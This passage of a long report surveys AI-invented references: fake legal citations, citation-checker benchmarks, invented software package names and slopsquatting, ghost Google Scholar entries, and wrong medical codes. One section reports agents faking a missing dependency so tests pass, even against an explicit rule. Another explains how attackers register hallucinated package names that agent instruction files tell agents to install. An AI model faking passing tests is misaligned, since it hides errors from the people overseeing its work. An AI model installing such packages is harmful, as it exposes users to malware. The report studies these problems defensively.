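Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and that the few they had found didn't support Mata's argument. The court searched too, then ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. The lawyers responded with excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that Varghese was not a real decision, and its docket number belonged to a different case.

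Schwartz had already looked for Varghese and found nothing. He testified that he thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." His reaction resembles that of the librarians' readers who don't believe that a book doesn't exist. But Castel found that Schwartz had consciously avoided the truth, so his testimony may be an excuse rather than a fair account of how a failed search misleads people.

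Castel attached a copy of the fake Varghese opinion to his ruling, and according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both imported its full text and removed it within a few days. Both have also occasionally linked an invented case in a court's opinion to the real case with the same citation. A reader who clicks such a link reaches a real decision, but should notice from its name that something is wrong.

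### How often ChatGPT produces them

Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT invents case citations by giving eight versions the same 92 drafting tasks, modelled on real filings that had contained AI errors. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit.

A citation counted as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name didn't match the volume and page. By this definition, versions of GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25% of their citations, and the best GPT-4o version, from 2024, hallucinated 1.23%. The rate rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025.

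The 6.57% combines references to nothing with references to the wrong case, so we can't tell from it which is more common. It also leaves out citations of real cases that don't support the argument, so it is a lower bound on bad citations. The newer models cited more cases per document than GPT-3.5 and chose less famous ones, so a person checking a draft has more to look up and is less likely to recognize a case by name.

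### A test of checkers on legal briefs

Liu and colleagues also built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short passages for testing whether AI can find bad citations. They took 1,000 passages from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case decided, which the researchers checked by hand.

They planted five kinds of error. A non-existent citation has an impossible volume, page or series. A name mismatch puts one real case's name beside another's volume and page. The other three are a wrong pincite, a quotation with a word or two changed, and a misrepresented holding (a false account of what the court decided).

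The models could take up to 30 steps per passage to search CourtListener and the web, open decisions, and search within them. Liu and colleagues published results in May 2026 and revised them in June. The table shows the share of each kind of error caught by GPT-5 and by Qwen3-8B, a small open model that did worst on the first two kinds.

| Planted error | GPT-5, May | GPT-5, June | Qwen3-8B, May |
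|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | Over 80% | 58.1% |
| Name mismatch | 97.1% | Over 80% | 52.9% |
| Misrepresented holding | 84.0% | 83.2% | 54.2% |
| Altered quotation | 82.6% | 95.2% | 32.6% |
| Wrong pincite | 18.2% | 52.8% | 16.4% |

In the May results, all five models caught a smaller share of name mismatches than of non-existent citations, but the gaps were only 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points. This gives little support to the idea that references to the wrong thing are much harder to catch. The percentages are consistent with a test of 31 non-existent citations and 68 mismatches, in which case GPT-5 would have missed two mismatches and no non-existent citations. If its true miss rate were 3% for both kinds, it would still have about a 40% chance of catching all 31 non-existent citations.

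The gap may also be small because of how the researchers planted the errors. They gave non-existent citations implausible numbers, such as the California volume 446 mentioned earlier, which a model might recognize as fake without searching. The invented citations in Mata had believable numbers.

The planted mismatches were unusually easy to catch for a different reason. Each used the first page of a real case, so a simple lookup would find that case and reveal the wrong name. At least nine of the twelve citations in Lee and Mata pointed to a later page. An index that lists only first pages would have returned nothing for them, leaving a checker to decide whether the case was invented or just missing from the index. LePhantomCite also has no separate category for an invented name on a real page, the most common error in Mata.

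GPT-5 had much more trouble with pincites, though a wrong pincite still leads to the right case. In May, Liu and colleagues blamed the free databases, which often lack the official page numbers. In June, they reported that about 20% of the decisions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. But GPT-5 missed 47% of the wrong pincites, so missing page numbers may not fully explain the problem.

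GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, compared with 62.8% for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8. But GPT-5 also raised more false alarms. In June, only 40.8% of the passages it flagged matched real errors, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code.

### Real cases missing from the free database

Many false alarms came from real decisions that CourtListener doesn't have. The May test included 129 such decisions. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24.0% of them, and the other four models flagged between 43.4% and 65.9%. The weaker models seem to have treated a failed lookup as proof that a case was invented.

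GPT-5 did better because it often kept looking. When CourtListener had no record of "1996 WL 451054", GPT-5 searched the web and found a court document with the same number and the case's name. But this persistence could also waste effort. In June, GPT-5 repeated an identical citation lookup in 39.7% of passages, often after finding nothing useful. It ran out of steps before it finished checking about 37% of the missed errors that the researchers examined.

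A failed lookup in CourtListener is fairly weak evidence that a citation is bad. Of the 27,949 different citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, 2,854 (10%) weren't there. Suppose a draft contains 1,000 citations and 66 are bad, about the rate for GPT-5.1. Even if all 66 pointed to nothing, roughly 95 of the 934 real ones would be missing too, so only about 41% of the failed lookups would be bad citations. Finding a different case on the cited page is much stronger evidence.

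Access to a fuller database would settle many of these doubts, but commercial services can charge up to $100 per search. People who represent themselves often can't afford that, and they are also the most likely to draft with AI. Canada has a free database covering all its courts, and a tribunal there has said that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.

### How courts count and punish each kind

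The most widely used count of AI errors in court comes from Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It had 1,455 entries in May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 on 12 October, of which 1,492 were American. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), published the same month, gives a total of 2,203, with 1,264 from 2026.

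Charlotin separates fabricated authorities from false quotations and misrepresented authorities. For Mata, he lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. His fabricated category doesn't distinguish an invented case whose page number leads nowhere from one whose page number leads to another case. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis's new warnings will make that distinction, with a separate label for a fictional name attached to a real but unrelated citation.

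Fabricated citations were the most common type of error in an analysis of incidents up to December 2025, according to Social Science Space, and misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Fabrications may rank first partly because they are easier to catch. A clerk can find out in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to see that it was misrepresented, so more misrepresentations probably go unnoticed and never enter the database.

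Researchers who study these errors tend to worry more about real cases cited for claims they don't support than about invented cases. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes invented cases as the simplest failure and a real source that doesn't justify the claim as a subtler one. Liu and colleagues consider misrepresented holdings the error most likely to distort a case's outcome. These are judgments about harm, and neither paper measured how often judges were misled.

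Judges have a legal reason to treat invented cases more severely than misdirected ones. A federal rule requires lawyers to base their positions on existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it. Castel noted that an incorrect statement of law alone isn't punishable under the rule, but that a fake opinion isn't existing law. A court mentioned earlier made a similar distinction when it fined a filer only for cases that nobody could locate.

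In practice, the penalties don't follow the type of error closely. Charlotin lists four American rulings from the same day, 13 November 2025:

| Errors | Who made them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One invented case and one invented legal rule | People representing themselves | $100 and the filing struck out |
| One invented case, one false quotation and one misrepresented case | Lawyer | Warning |
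| One false quotation | Lawyer | Had to file the ruling in all of the lawyer's own pending cases in Vermont's superior court |
| Three misrepresented cases | Lawyer | Public censure |

The lawyer who was censured hadn't invented any cases, while the lawyer who had invented cases received only a warning. Four rulings from different courts can't show a general pattern, but they show that a lawyer can be sanctioned even when the cited cases are real.

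How a lawyer responds after being caught seems to matter a great deal. Castel wrote that the record in Mata would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's reply. Instead, they defended the fake cases, and he fined them and their firm $5,000. Vaquill quotes similar remarks from two federal appeals courts in 2026. It also describes an Oregon case in which the judge called it a coverup when lawyers deleted the fake citations but kept the statements of law those citations had supported.

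New rules on checking citations differ in which errors they cover. Florida's supreme court changed its rules in May 2026 to require anyone filing to verify that the authorities exist and are accurately cited. That covers an invented case and a real page cited under the wrong name, but it is less clear whether it covers a correctly cited case that doesn't support the argument. Texas has proposed a rule that would also cover quotations and holdings.

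## Can an invented name become real later?

An invented name becomes real if somebody registers it, and registering a software package name is free. Most Python packages, which are bundles of reusable code, come from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages come from one called npm. Programmers install a package by typing a short command that includes its name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, notes that anyone with an email address can publish a package and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

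Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, describes registering the npm name react-codeshift on 14 January 2026. No package with that name had ever existed. A language model had apparently combined the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The invented name first appeared in October 2025, in a batch of AI-written instruction files for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands. People copied the files, and by January, 237 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift.

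Before Eriksen registered the name, that command failed. Afterwards it installed Eriksen's empty package, so 237 references to nothing became references to the wrong thing, although nobody had edited them. After the first day, the package continued to get one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but download counts don't show who was downloading.

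Other unclaimed names still appear online. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found some on 120 web domains, in files written for AI agents to read.

### What a wrong package name can do

| What has that name | When someone installs it | When the code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The install fails | The code can't find the package |
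| An unrelated package | The install succeeds | The code usually fails, because the functions it needs aren't there |
| A harmful package | The install succeeds, and harmful code may run immediately | The damage may already be done |

*Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives examples of names that belong to unrelated packages. A model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDFs may suggest installing "tabula", which formats tables as plain text and was last updated in 2012. The right package is tabula-py. Similarly, "haystack" searches a running program's memory, while the popular toolkit for building AI applications is haystack-ai. These are wrong-object references, like the "jwt" package mentioned earlier, and nobody set up the names as traps.

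An unrelated package is often easy to detect once the code runs, because it usually lacks the functions the code calls. For example, code that calls tabula to read a PDF will stop with an error if the installed package is an unrelated one with the same name. The function names help expose the wrong package, much as the title in a citation helps expose a wrong DOI.

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that models tend to invent, so that people who follow a model's advice install harmful code. Packages in both languages can run code during installation, so the harm can happen before any error appears.

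Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, report that half of the invented names their software flagged were already on PyPI (about 90 of 179 flags). They asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for Python code and passed its failures to a larger one. But the software took names from import lines as well as install commands, and the two often differ in Python. For example, programmers install an image library as "Pillow" but import it as "PIL". At least 54 of the 90 flags were for names like this, including 36 for "pil". Many of those import lines were probably correct, and would cause a problem only if someone used the imported name to install the package. The result therefore doesn't show that half of all invented names lead to a registered package.

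### How often models invent package names

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands and also asked each model which packages its code or the task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from copies of the registries dated 10 January 2024.

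Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 440,445 (19.7%) were invented. Excluding repeats, there were 205,474 invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models (all versions of GPT) and 21.7% for the open models.

Many of the invented names were predictable. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can find the recurring names by asking the same questions as everyone else. However, 81% of the distinct names were each produced by only one model, so most would have reached only that model's users.

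Of 76,489 distinct package names that models invented for Python, 6,705 (8.7%) belonged to real JavaScript packages on npm. Spracklen and colleagues attribute this to models confusing the two languages, though some matches may be coincidences, since npm had about nine times as many packages as PyPI. Either way, a checker that searched both registries would wrongly accept these names. Only 133 of the invented names belonged to packages that had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 and were then deleted.

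Those rates describe models from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. DeepSeek, the only open model, did about as well as the others. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines rather than asking the models to list packages. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of all five.

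Models seem to do worse when the user supplies the false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers told 17 models that they were on a deadline and needed a particular npm package, which didn't exist. Sixteen answered as if the package existed. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an install command, example code and a security tip. The result comes from one prompt, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't give a general rate.

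Coding agents can look packages up before suggesting them. *Slopsquatting*, an earlier comparison by the security company TrendAI, found that agents with web search invented about half as many names as models working alone. TrendAI tried the agents on only the ten tasks, out of 100, that had caused the most inventions, so everyday use may be much safer. Schipper collected every install command that agents had proposed on his own computer in August 2026 and found 34 different names. All but one were in a registry, and the other was a tool he had written but never published. These commands came from only one programmer's work, and a name's presence in a registry doesn't prove that it was the right package.

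The same problem affects code repositories, the online folders where projects keep their code. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that models named the wrong owner for 92% of recent popular repositories, and that coding assistants acted on some of the wrong addresses.

### Does invented code fail harmlessly?

The programmer Simon Willison argues that invented functions and packages are the least dangerous mistakes a model makes in code. "With code you get a powerful form of fact checking for free," he writes in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025). If a model invents a function, running the code produces an error, which the programmer or the model can fix. Willison worries more about code that runs but does the wrong thing.

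The distinction between a reference to the wrong thing and a reference to nothing works well for functions. Whether a function exists depends on the version of the library on the programmer's computer, and a stranger can't add a function to that copy. An invented function that fails today will also fail tomorrow unless the programmer updates the library.

An invented package name fails only until someone registers it, which a stranger can do at any time. Churilov found that of 2,282 names the five models had invented, 25 (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. One had contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22, and some may belong to researchers or people with honest projects.

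Willison's argument therefore held for about 99% of these names over six months. If 4.5% of the package names in models' answers are invented and 1.1% of those are later registered, about 5 in every 10,000 names would lead to a package that didn't exist when the model wrote the answer. This assumes that models mention the registered names as often as other invented names, but an attacker would choose the ones they mention most.

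Publishing the names doesn't seem to have attracted many attackers. Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident from April to November 2026, and only one of the 104 was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. The groups were too small to detect a modest increase.

At least 23 package names had hosted malware before the models suggested them. The registries had since removed it, but anyone who followed the same suggestion before the removal could have installed it.

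Willison's argument also assumes that somebody responds sensibly to the error. Matter (2026) tested this in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, using small projects that needed a package the agent couldn't obtain, for example because it was on a private server. The agent had to set up the project and get its tests to pass, and the honest response was to report that this was impossible.

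In all 16 runs of one agent system, SetupX, the agent faked the missing package so that the tests passed. When Matter added an explicit rule against this to the agent's instructions, the agent still did it in 15 of 24 runs. In a simpler system with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, the agent did not fake the package in any of the 16 runs. The missing packages were supposed to exist somewhere, so the results may not apply exactly to invented names. But they show that an agent can hide an error that a programmer would otherwise have seen.

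### Invented papers that gain an entry

An invented paper can also start to appear in searches. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how this happens in Google Scholar. The software reads the bibliographies of the papers it indexes and tries to match each reference to a document. When it can't find a match, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". The entry usually has no link to the text, but it has a title, authors and a count of the papers that cite it.

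These entries have a legitimate use, because many real works exist only in print or on sites that Google Scholar doesn't index. However, an invented paper can get one in the same way. Tay discusses a nonexistent paper with 43 citations, evidently the one Ben Williamson found under his own name. A search for its title would have found nothing before the entry existed, but now turns up what looks like a well-cited paper.

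Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the paper. ChatGPT replied that the paper existed, and it pointed to a web page from a journal that had cited the paper. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake after finding a social media post about it.

AI may not have started this error. Some of the papers that contain it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, though Tay doubts that all the dates are right because the journals are so poor. Google Scholar entries can make human mistakes look real too.

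An invented paper with a Google Scholar entry is still easier to expose than a harmful package registered under an invented name, because anyone who tries to read the paper will find no text, while the package contains real files. But the entry can mislead people who check only that the title appears in Google Scholar. Tay adds that some library systems turn such a reference into a catalogue record with a button for requesting a copy.

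Not every index creates these entries. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to list only works they can match to a record. Their weakness is that loose matching can attach an invented reference to a similar real paper, as may have happened with some of the PMIDs in the *Lancet* audit.

### The answer depends on the date

A lookup shows what a registry contains that day, which may differ from what it contained when the model wrote the name.

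| When the model wrote the name | When someone looked it up | What the lookup suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | Unused | Invented, which is correct |
| Unused | In use | Real, which is wrong |
| In use | Removed | Invented, which is wrong |
| In use | In use | Real, though it may be the wrong package |

In the first versions of the study, Churilov compared names from answers the models wrote in April 2026 with package lists from 2025, so some real names were counted as invented. When Churilov checked 2,464 of the supposedly invented names against the live registries in November 2026, 161 belonged to packages that had existed when the models mentioned them.

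Checking only the live registries would have caused the opposite error by making the 25 names registered since April look real. Churilov avoided this by comparing each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. This didn't always work for removed packages, since the registry may no longer show when they first appeared. Anyone who repeats such a test needs to know when the lookups took place.

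A name missing from npm can still be real. For example, "@ember/service" is a correct import in Ember, a JavaScript framework, but it has no npm entry of its own because it comes inside a larger package. Churilov notes that outsiders can't register names beginning with "@ember/" because that prefix belongs to the organization behind Ember.

### What dated lists and approved lists prevent

A programmer can check the package names a model suggests against a saved copy of the registry's list. A copy from January 2026 would block any name registered since then. Spracklen and colleagues call filtering by a list of existing packages ineffective, because an attacker can register an invented name and get it onto the list. That is true if the list updates automatically, but a saved copy would include the attacker's package only after somebody refreshed it.

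A dated copy of the registry can't block a bad package that was already there when the copy was made. A January 2026 copy, for example, would allow tabula, which is much older. A dated copy also blocks good packages added later. PyPI had about 573,000 packages when Spracklen and colleagues did their study and about 857,000 names in July 2026. If few have disappeared, a copy from the time of the study would now be missing about a third of the registry.

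Researchers can also rebuild a past list. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) used package names and release dates from the registries to work out which names were in use on a given day. Unlike a copy saved on that day, a rebuilt list omits packages that the registry deleted before the researchers collected the data.

An approved list contains only packages that somebody has reviewed. It can block both a newly registered malicious package and an old unrelated one, if the reviewer recognizes them. That can be hard because, as Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) warn in *Package Hallucinations*, attackers can write convincing documentation and build a fake project page. Someone also has to keep the list up to date.

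Even a good approved list doesn't show whether a package suits the task, so a model can still choose a safe package that does the wrong job. Approving a name also doesn't guarantee that later versions are safe. Spracklen and colleagues therefore recommend recording a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for each approved file. If the file changes, the hash no longer matches and the installer can reject it.

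*PackMonitor* (2026) describes an attempt to eliminate invented package names by monitoring a model's output while the model writes. If such a monitor accepts every name in the live registry, it will also accept an invented name that an attacker has registered.

Registries can protect everyone by blocking an invented name from being registered. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team an earlier list of more than 100 invented Python names, the team replied that only 41 could be registered. PyPI's rules and its list of prohibited names already blocked the rest. An install command for a blocked name will keep failing, which is the condition Willison's argument depends on.

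Some academic search tools use a similar restriction to prevent invented references. Tay describes a design in which the software assigns a code to each document it retrieves, and the model cites documents only by code. An ordinary program then checks that the code belongs to a retrieved document and inserts the full reference from the database. The model never writes a title or a DOI, so it can't invent one, but it can still cite a real paper that doesn't support its claim.

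## Is a valid but wrong medical code worse than an impossible one?

Billing software usually rejects an impossible diagnosis code, because it checks each code against an official list. A valid code for the wrong disease passes that check. When language models give wrong codes from memory, most of those codes are valid, so the check misses most of the errors.

### The codes and the lists behind them

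American doctors and hospitals record diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, the US version of the World Health Organization's disease classification. The codes form a tree in which the first three characters give a category, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes, and up to four more add detail. In *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*, Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026) count 74,719 active codes in the April 2026 release. Insurers accept only the most detailed codes, which coders call billable, so E11 is a real category but too vague to bill.

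Records systems also use SNOMED CT, a larger vocabulary that covers symptoms, procedures and body parts as well as diseases. Its identifiers are long numbers that end in a check digit, like ISBNs. For drugs, the US National Drug Code (NDC) identifies one company's product in one package size, while RxNorm gives a drug of a given strength and form the same number whoever makes it.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, uses software that checks each diagnosis against a table of valid codes and treats any code missing from the table as invalid, according to the health services company Optum. A table from Iowa HHS, the state's health department, shows that Medicare returns a claim with an invalid code to the provider, while Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, denies it. Stedi, a company that passes claims from providers to insurers, now rejects claims with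 nonexistent or nonbillable codes before they reach insurers, according to its *Introducing claim edits for invalid diagnosis codes* (2025).

Rejecting a claim with an impossible code takes up time and delays payment, but somebody learns that the code is wrong. Records software can also check whether a code exists, though a code in a letter or a research spreadsheet may never be checked.

### One patient and three codes

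Suppose a patient has anemia because of chronic kidney disease.

| Code | Meaning | Result of the list check |
|---|---|---|
| D63.1 | Anemia in chronic kidney disease | Passes, and is correct |
| D63.0 | Anemia in neoplastic disease (a tumor, often cancer) | Passes, but is wrong |
| D63.2 | None | Fails |

AllICD10Codes' *Manifestation Codes* reproduces a list from Medicare's manual for checking claims. The list includes D63.0, D63.1 and D63.8, but not D63.2. It covers conditions that result from another disease, as all D63 codes do, so it would include D63.2 if that code existed.

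Nothing in D63.0 itself shows that it is wrong, but the rest of the claim may, because coders must also record the disease behind the anemia. D63.0 beside a code for kidney disease, with no code for a tumor, should make a careful reader suspicious. Medicare's software checks for a few conflicts of this kind. *Definitions of Medicare Code Edits* (2022) includes a check for diagnoses that conflict with the patient's age, but an adult of any age can have either kind of anemia.

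The list also changes every year. According to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026), the update of 1 October 2026 added 190 codes and deleted 30. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released* lists among the deleted codes S23.420A, which stood for a first visit for a sprain of the joint between the breastbone and the collarbone. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, applies the new list by date of treatment, so S23.420A is still valid for a visit in September 2026 but not for one in October. A model that learned the code from older text can't account for this change without a lookup.

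### How many wrong codes are real codes

The best-known test is now mainly of historical interest. *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on 27,320 codes from a year of records at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The models received each code's standard description and had to supply the code without a lookup tool. The codes came from ICD-10-CM, its predecessor ICD-9-CM, and CPT, which covers procedures.

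GPT-4 did best, with exact matches for 45.9% of the ICD-9-CM codes, 33.9% of the ICD-10-CM codes and 49.8% of the CPT codes. Llama2-70b, an open model, got less than 3% right in each system. These rates weight rare and common diseases equally. In a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes that favoured common diagnoses, GPT-4 got 75.5% right.

Most of GPT-4's wrong answers were real codes:

| Code system | Real and billable | Real but too vague to bill | Nonexistent |
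|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.9% |
| ICD-10-CM | 68.8% | 12.7% | 18.5% |
| CPT | 93.9% | (all CPT codes are billable) | 6.1% |

A billing check would therefore have missed about 69% of GPT-4's ICD-10-CM errors. Some of those errors were harmless. Two doctors compared the meanings of the codes in the sample of 200 and found that about a quarter of GPT-4's 46 inexact answers were either equivalent to the right code or correct but more general.

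Many wrong ICD-10-CM codes are real because they are usually in the right category. A random string would almost never be a real code, since seven characters allow billions of combinations and fewer than 75,000 are in use. But about 86% of GPT-4's wrong codes matched the right one for at least three characters, which usually means the category was correct, and a large share of the plausible endings within a category are real codes. Invented DOIs often match those of real articles for the same reason.

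Models were also poor at recognizing impossible codes. In *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, Lee and Lindsey (2024) mixed real codes with altered ones and asked eight models to describe only the real ones. Seven of the eight scored zero, and GPT-4 scored 36%. The test itself may have been flawed, because the published example treats A12.01 as a real ICD-10 code, but ICD-10 has no category A12.

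Later tests also found low accuracy without a lookup. In *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications*, Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea (2026) tested eight open models. The best, Llama-3.1-70B, gave the right code for 31.9% of 12,542 ICD-10 descriptions. On the newer ICD-11, no model got more than 0.3% right. The researchers counted nonexistent codes and valid but wrong codes together, so their results can't be compared with GPT-4's split between the two.

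They also ran the test in reverse, asking for the description of each code. Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact official wording for 2,131 ICD-10 codes, but it had failed to produce 1,189 of those codes from their descriptions. Of the 4,007 codes it had produced correctly, it gave the exact wording for only 942. Asking a model to translate its own code back into a description would therefore be a poor check, at least if the wording had to match exactly.

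### SNOMED CT and its check digit

A check digit should make most invented codes easy to catch. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, using three recent models and 272 hospital discharge summaries. In one version of the task, they marked phrases in the summaries and asked the models for the SNOMED CT code of each.

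| Model | Correct | Real but wrong | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |

The middle column follows from the other two. Between 68% and 80% of the wrong codes were real, even though the codes include a check digit. Lucky guesses can't account for many of them. In most versions of the task, more than 99% of the malformed codes had a bad check digit. A guessed check digit is right about one time in ten, as with ISBNs. Opus's 14% of nonexistent codes would therefore imply only one or two codes per 100 answers that passed by luck, far fewer than the 41 that were real but wrong. Most of those 41 were probably real codes that the model had memorized and matched to the wrong phrase.

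Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used the company's software to make much of the answer key. They acknowledge that this favours their own product. Some of the "wrong" codes may be reasonable alternatives that the key doesn't include.

GPT-5.2 also tended to give codes from other vocabularies. For MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, it sometimes gave 787-2, which is a correct code for that test in LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests and other measurements. At other times it gave 33728-7, the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumor. A checker that searched every medical vocabulary would accept both codes.

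### Coding a whole hospital stay

Coders usually start from a patient's record, not a tidy description. Vals AI's *MedCode* (2026) tests models on 2,755 records of hospital stays. Two professional coders independently assigned ICD-10-CM codes to each record, then settled their differences. On 19 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 63.57%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 59.06% and Gemini 4 Argon with 58.80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.49%.

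Most of the errors were missed diagnoses. Even the best models did poorly when Vals AI looked only at the code's category, so near misses explain little of the poor results. When a model leaves out a code, the error is neither an impossible code nor a valid but wrong one, and checking the model's codes against a list of valid codes can't catch it. Vals AI doesn't report how many of the codes that models gave were nonexistent.

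### Systems that can output only listed codes

Some systems can't output an impossible code because a program discards any code that isn't in the list. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) describes one in which a language model proposes ICD-10-CM codes and a program looks them up. The program also checks for supporting text, phrases such as "no evidence of", and conditions the patient had only in the past.

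In a test on 5,000 cases, all the final codes existed, but 12% didn't belong to the patient. The abstract gives that figure as 8%. Yu also tested GPT-4 for comparison and reports that 92% of its codes were correct and 9% didn't exist, which can't both be right because they add up to 101%. The design rules out nonexistent codes, so that result doesn't depend on these numbers, but the other results need caution.

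Discarding impossible codes can also remove diagnoses from the record. Suppose a model gives 100 codes, of which 70 are right, 24 are valid but wrong and 6 are impossible. If a filter deletes the six, the remaining 94 codes include the same 24 wrong ones, and up to six diagnoses are lost. A rejected claim would have gone back to somebody who could fix it. If the system instead replaces the six with listed codes and gets half of them right, total errors fall from 30 to 27, but errors that pass the list check rise from 24 to 27.

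Singh and colleagues avoid impossible codes by having a model work down the ICD-10-CM tree. The program first lists the chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and the model picks those that fit the patient's record. The program then lists the branches under each chosen chapter, and the process continues until the model reaches billable codes. The program accepts only listed choices, so every final code is real and billable.

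The system scored 0.709 when it had only the 50 most common codes to choose from, and 0.527 with 15,761. The score, called F1, combines precision (*P*, the share of the system's codes that are right) with recall (*R*, the share of the right codes that it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With all the codes available, the model's precision was 0.565 and its recall was 0.493. About 43% of the codes it gave were therefore not among those the hospital had billed, although all of them would pass a check against the list of valid codes. HCC Buddy's *An ICD coding model scored 0.709 on a 50-code subset* (2026) notes that a valid, billable code has passed only the edit check.

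The true error rate may be lower than 43%, because hospitals don't bill for every condition a patient has. The billed codes can also include diagnoses that the notes don't mention. In one case, the system missed a code for high blood lipids, which the discharge note didn't mention. Singh and colleagues used a small model and trained it on only 5,000 notes, so a larger system might do better.

Choosing from a list can work well when the task is easier. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), 33 models chose from search results in ICPC-2, a much smaller classification for primary care. Most models returned almost no invalid codes, and 28 of the 33 reached an F1 above 0.8.

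A search step removed nearly all impossible SNOMED CT codes but did not make most of the answers right. Born and colleagues had each model find medical phrases and choose a code for each phrase from the five closest entries. GPT-5.2 then gave no nonexistent codes, and the two Claude models gave one each. Opus's score for how closely its labelled text matched the answer key rose from 9% to 15%. KIRI, a specialized dictionary-based program, scored 50%.

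### Near and far errors

Some wrong codes are much closer to the right one than others. Singh and colleagues' system found the right chapter about 80% of the time but the exact code only 49% of the time. That gap somewhat overstates the number of near misses, because a code for a different disease in the same chapter also counts as finding the chapter. When Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for codes on the right branch, the overall score rose from 0.527 to 0.623.

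Lunardi and colleagues counted the steps through the ICD-10 tree between each wrong code and the right one. The average ranged from 2.9 to 4.8 steps, depending on the model, out of a possible 14. Two codes under the same parent are two steps apart, one up and one down, so the typical error was a little further away than a sibling code. They tested combinations of model, task and prompt across five classifications, and in about 91% of these combinations, errors were significantly closer to the right answer than random codes would have been.

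The distance between two codes in the tree is only a rough guide to the harm of confusing them. D63.0 and D63.1 are siblings, but one suggests that the patient has a tumor and the other that the patient has kidney disease. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are neighbouring categories, and confusing them may not change what the hospital earns, but it matters a great deal to the patient, because people with type 1 can't safely go without insulin.

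Using the wrong sibling code can also be a small clinical mistake but a large billing one. According to CMS, Medicare's payment group for a hospital stay depends partly on whether the secondary diagnoses count as complications or major complications. Medicare has long treated chronic systolic heart failure (I50.22) as a complication and a sudden worsening of the same condition (I50.23) as a major one. A later doctor can see from either code that the patient has systolic heart failure, but the wrong code can move the stay into a different payment group.

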